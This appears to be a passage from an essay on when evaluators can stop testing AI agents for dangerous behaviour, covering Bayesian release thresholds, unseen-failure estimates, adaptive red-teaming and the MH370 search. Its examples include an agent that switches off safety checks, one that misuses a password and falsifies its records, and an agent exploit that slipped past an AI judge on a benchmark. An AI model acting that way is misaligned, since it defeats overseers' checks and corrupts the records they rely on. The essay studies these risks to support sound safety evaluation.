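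| 1,000 | 46 hours | 19% |
| 4,900 | 400 hours | 59% |
| 10,000 | 820 hours | 76% |
| 100,000 | 3,600 hours | 96% |

Looking one hour ahead is enough here because a find has the same value everywhere. Iida showed that when values differ, this method can end a search too soon. In one example, the target has a 45% chance of being in box 1, where finding it earns 2, and a 55% chance of being in box 2, where finding it earns 0.8. Each unit spent on searching returns an expected 0.90 in box 1 and 0.98 in box 2, so neither search seems worth starting. But starting with box 2 produces an average profit of 0.035, because a failed search there makes it more likely that the target is in box 1, where the reward is larger.

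An evaluator is in a similar position when the worst harm lies in one of the less likely regions. Comparing whole testing plans is then safer than judging each hour of testing separately. The effect is weaker than in Iida's example because a failed search for a dangerous behaviour also makes it more likely that there is nothing to find, whereas Iida's target is certainly in one of the boxes.

### When the evidence is enough to decide

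Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs L times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

L × (probability that it is dangerous) ≤ (probability that it is acceptable)

Dividing both sides by L and by the probability that the model is acceptable gives

posterior odds ≤ 1/L

By Bayes' rule, the test results therefore justify release when

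likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur uses this threshold to convert a tolerance for risk into a number of tests. If a regulator considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01. This takes 915 prompts with no dangerous behaviour if the rate that counts as dangerous is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

For the agent that may switch off safety checks, the prior odds are 0.43, so L = 100 requires a likelihood ratio of 0.023. The 400-hour search produced a ratio of 0.406, which justifies release only if L is below about 6, or about 4 after allowing for the doubt about the software tests. Reaching 0.023 would take about 4,300 hours if every detection rate is right. With the 30% doubt about the software tests, the ratio can never fall below 0.15, so release cannot be justified for any L above about 16.

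More of the same testing may therefore no longer be worthwhile even though the agent is still not fit for release. The experts should then stop that kind of testing, and the developer should hold the agent back, change it or release it for fewer uses. After the 400 hours, the chance that the agent switches off safety checks on software projects is only about 2%, so a release limited to those projects would be justified for L up to about 48. Allowing for the doubt about the software tests raises the chance to nearly 7% and lowers the limit to about 14.

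The value of a test also depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If the developer would release the model, a test is valuable because it may find the behaviour before release. If the developer would hold the model back, clean results are valuable only if they could eventually bring the odds below the threshold. A test that could not change the decision may still help with repairs, but it is not a reason to postpone the decision.

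Choosing the loss ratio L is a value judgement that the developer is poorly placed to make alone. The developer bears much of the loss from a delay, while users and outsiders bear much of the harm from a dangerous release, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set L too low. A developer that chooses L after seeing the results can also pick a value that permits release. Kaur recommends fixing the decision criteria in advance and publishing L and the prior odds with the results.

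### Estimating what remains unseen

These calculations concern a behaviour that the evaluator can name. For kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, statisticians have a simple estimate. Suppose 2,000 random tests reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests:

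5 / 2,000 = 0.25%

Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented the method during the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts in its chapter on the German navy's Enigma cipher. To see why it works, let q_i be the share of tests in which kind i appears. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n tests, divided by n, is

Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^(n−1)

The average chance that the next test shows a kind missing from the first n is

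Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^n

These are almost equal when each kind is rare. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to false statements by language models, cites a proof that the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average, where n is the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, that is 0.05 percentage points.

A single estimate can be wrong by much more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, the typical error in that worst case is 1.8 percentage points, seven times the estimate. With only five kinds seen exactly once, random variation is probably around 0.1 points.

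The estimate also depends on how the grader sorts failures into kinds, and it doesn't measure how harmful an unseen kind would be. If the tests find no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too confident. After 2,000 clean tests, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.15%.

Software testers can avoid this last problem when they use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats the paths that inputs take through the program as species to discover. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that the chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of revealing a new bug, so testers can estimate the remaining risk even if they have found no bugs. They can then set a stopping rule. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example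 of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

The time since the last discovery is a less reliable measure of progress than the Good-Turing estimate. *STADS* found that measures of this kind, including a median over the last 11 discoveries, generally overestimated the chance of finding something new. The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high when discoveries depend on one another, because reaching one new function may lead to a long chain of others. An agent that misuses a password and then falsifies its records could inflate an evaluator's count in the same way.

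Language models have no close equivalent of a code path. An evaluator could group transcripts by what the agent did, harmless or not, and count the groups that contain only one transcript. The resulting estimate would put an upper bound on the risk only if every dangerous behaviour appeared as a new group. It would also apply only to similar testing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as covering an attacker who has no more resources than the assessor and whose fuzzer is no more efficient.

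### What adaptive testing does to the estimate

The derivation assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the result adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, so an estimate based on earlier tests can understate the chance that the next test finds one. They propose two classes of estimator to correct for this.

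Adaptive red-teaming of language models can also distort the estimate by becoming repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three separate runs of an attacker that learned from its successes. By round 12, its attacks succeeded more often than at the start, but those aimed at the same behaviour were 37% to 39% less varied in meaning. The drop was smaller among attacks of similar length. A narrowing attacker produces more repeats and fewer failures seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls even if many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. *CART* varies its later tests to avoid repeating the same wording, but they still depend on earlier results. To get a usable estimate, an evaluator should draw a separate set of tests at random and calculate the estimate from those alone.

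Researchers have begun applying such methods to language models, though mostly to study knowledge and variety of answers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a smoothed version of the estimate to calculate how many theorems and diseases models could name but had not. The models' answers typically included only 20% to 50% of the estimated total, and counting the unseen items changed the models' ranking. A short test may similarly under-represent dangerous capabilities.

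*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) studies cases with very few responses per question. In its example, the meanings seen so far account for 79% of the probability, and 21 unseen meanings have a 1% chance each. Five more responses would reveal about one new meaning on average, so an evaluator could easily see nothing new and stop too early.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations a tester has seen too rarely, as well as those never seen. Because one clean test in a region is hardly better than none, an evaluator could use this to estimate the share of real use that falls in regions with fewer than, say, 100 tests.

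If two teams test independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many kinds of failure exist, a method called capture-recapture. If one team finds 12 kinds, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have seen 16 of these, so about four remain. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that researchers have used this method to judge how complete a language model's security audit is. It warns that the method breaks down when the lists of findings depend on each other. Teams that try the same attacks will find the same failures, which enlarges the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The estimate is also too low when some failures are hard for every team to find.

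### The search for flight MH370

The question of when to stop searching for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 has come up several times. The aircraft disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Satellite signals suggested it had flown on for hours and come down near a curve across the southern Indian Ocean known as the seventh arc. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search. The ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017) records that ships scanned more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed with sonar. Analysts marked 661 areas of interest, and the searchers investigated the 82 most promising. They found four shipwrecks but no aircraft.

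The searchers had good evidence that their equipment worked. The ATSB's *MH370* (2016), a review of the search, reports that every sonar system first had to detect five targets placed on the seabed. The targets lay in 650 metres of water, far shallower than much of the search area, so this positive control was easier than the real task in at least one respect. The review put overall confidence at more than 95% that the search would have detected the wreckage if it was in the area searched.

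The same review identified another 25,000 square kilometres, mostly further north, as the most likely place for the wreck. The experts agreed on the need to search it, but the governments of Malaysia, Australia and China suspended the search in January 2017. According to the ATSB's *MH370 search overview*, their condition for resuming was credible new evidence that could identify the aircraft's specific location. That is a stricter test than comparing value with cost, because a map can make success likely enough to justify another search without identifying a specific location.

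In 2018, the US company Ocean Infinity searched immediately north of the previous area, bringing the total to nearly 200,000 square kilometres, and also found nothing. *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (Gartland, 2026) reports that the company carried out another mission earlier in 2026. *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) reports that it resumed on 6 December, with 60 days to search a target area of about 7,400 square kilometres.

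### Map, sensors or assumptions

A failed search may mean that the wreck lies outside the area searched or that the sensors missed it. Suppose the map had placed 90% of the probability inside the area and the sonar had a 95% chance of detecting the wreck there. The chance of finding nothing was then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145

After the search fails, there is a 69% chance that the wreck lies outside the area and a 31% chance that the sonar missed it. If the map had placed only 70% of the probability inside the area, the chance of a miss would be about 10%. The failed search is therefore mainly evidence against the map, but the more probability the map places inside the area, the more likely it is that the sonar missed the wreck.

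A later check gives the sonar analysis some support. The ATSB's *MH370 data review joint statement* reports that specialists re-examined images of 4,900 square kilometres of seabed and found 11 objects that the original search had not analysed, none of them from an aircraft. The check covered only a small part of the search area, and it tested how well people had read the images more than it tested the sonar itself.

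The map's errors probably came from its assumptions. The analysts initially treated five autopilot settings as equally likely. The satellite data then favoured two of them, which led towards the southern part of the search area. When searchers found nothing there, settings that led further north became more likely. Experienced pilots also told the review that crews usually used one of two settings, only one of which the satellite data had favoured. The analysts also assumed that the aircraft had come down within 25 nautical miles of the arc, because the evidence pointed to a steep, uncontrolled descent. If someone had glided it down, it could have gone much further.

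When the review updated its map, it removed the searched areas altogether. In the example with 90% of the probability inside, that would discard the 31% chance that the sonar had missed the wreck. The experts also concluded that searching the extra 25,000 square kilometres would exhaust the prospective areas. That conclusion depends on the same assumptions as the map, so it is not evidence for them.

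Checking the assumptions behind a search can be more useful than searching further. In the search for a missing aircraft, comparing a computer simulation of drifting debris with where and when pieces had washed ashore made it much less likely that the wreckage was in the unsearched area to the south, and supported the unsearched area to the north. After a long run of clean tests, an evaluator can likewise spend the next hours on a new positive control or on records of real use.

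The contract for the current MH370 search also changes who decides when to stop. Ocean Infinity will receive $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing otherwise, according to Inquisitr's *MH370 search resumes more than 12 years after plane vanished* (2026). On the fee alone, a search costing $7 million would be worthwhile for the company if it had more than a 10% chance of success. AI developers can offer similar rewards for finding dangerous behaviour. But outside testers paid only for finds have little reason to record tests that find nothing, and the developer needs those records to interpret a null result.

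### More testing or monitoring after release

When a release date is close, a developer may prefer to release the model and monitor it. Real use provides far more chances to see a rare failure. A behaviour that 2,000 tests would almost certainly miss may appear ten times in a million uses, but those ten failures may harm people.

If a monitor catches each occurrence of a dangerous behaviour independently with probability s, it misses an average of 1/s − 1 occurrences before its first catch. A monitor that catches half of them misses one on average, and one that reads only 0.2% of the traffic misses about 500. Monitoring can therefore be a reasonable substitute for further testing when a developer can undo the harm or compensate for it, but not when even a single occurrence is unacceptable. It is also a poor substitute when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw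 every copy.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public incidents involving AI systems and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them (53%). People discovered those failures through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The median time to detection across all 36 was 72 hours. The 53% is not a reliable estimate for monitoring in general, because the sample could not include incidents that nobody noticed and may have missed failures that monitors caught early and that never became public.

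A 72-hour delay in detecting a dangerous behaviour matters more for a widely used model. At a billion uses a day, a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 would occur about 30,000 times before anyone noticed. At 10,000 uses a day, there would be a 26% chance of it occurring at least once in the same period. A developer can therefore reduce the harm from late detection by releasing a model to a small group first and expanding access only after a set number of uses without a serious failure.

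Monitors that look for listed kinds of misbehaviour are especially likely to miss new ones. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes an AI judge that dismissed an agent's exploit as a routine step until the researchers gave it a report describing the problem. Their alternative looks for unusual patterns of behaviour without a list of categories, and it exposed a flaw in the coding benchmark Commit0. After the researchers fixed the flaw, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A developer who relies on monitoring needs some method of this kind to look for unlisted misbehaviour.

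Deadlines also affect testing across a series of models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model an evaluator who reports the highest level of danger that any test has revealed. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, the chance of noticing that a model at level y has passed a threshold y* is

1 − exp(−r(y − y*))

This is close to zero when a model has only just crossed the threshold and, with r = 2, reaches 63% when the model is half a unit past the threshold. Competition between developers can lengthen the delay by leaving fewer resources for testing. The paper recommends dividing investment between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. An evaluator who stops as soon as the current model seems acceptable may have no suitable test ready for the next one.

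The developer of the agent that may switch off safety checks could first release it only for software projects and require a person to approve any attempt to disable a check. If the agent then did 3,000 typical tasks without an improper attempt, the rule of three would put the rate of such attempts in that kind of work below 0.1%, provided that the agent behaves the same when it knows a person will see the request. The developer would not allow its use on industrial equipment until the experts had a test that could find the behaviour there.
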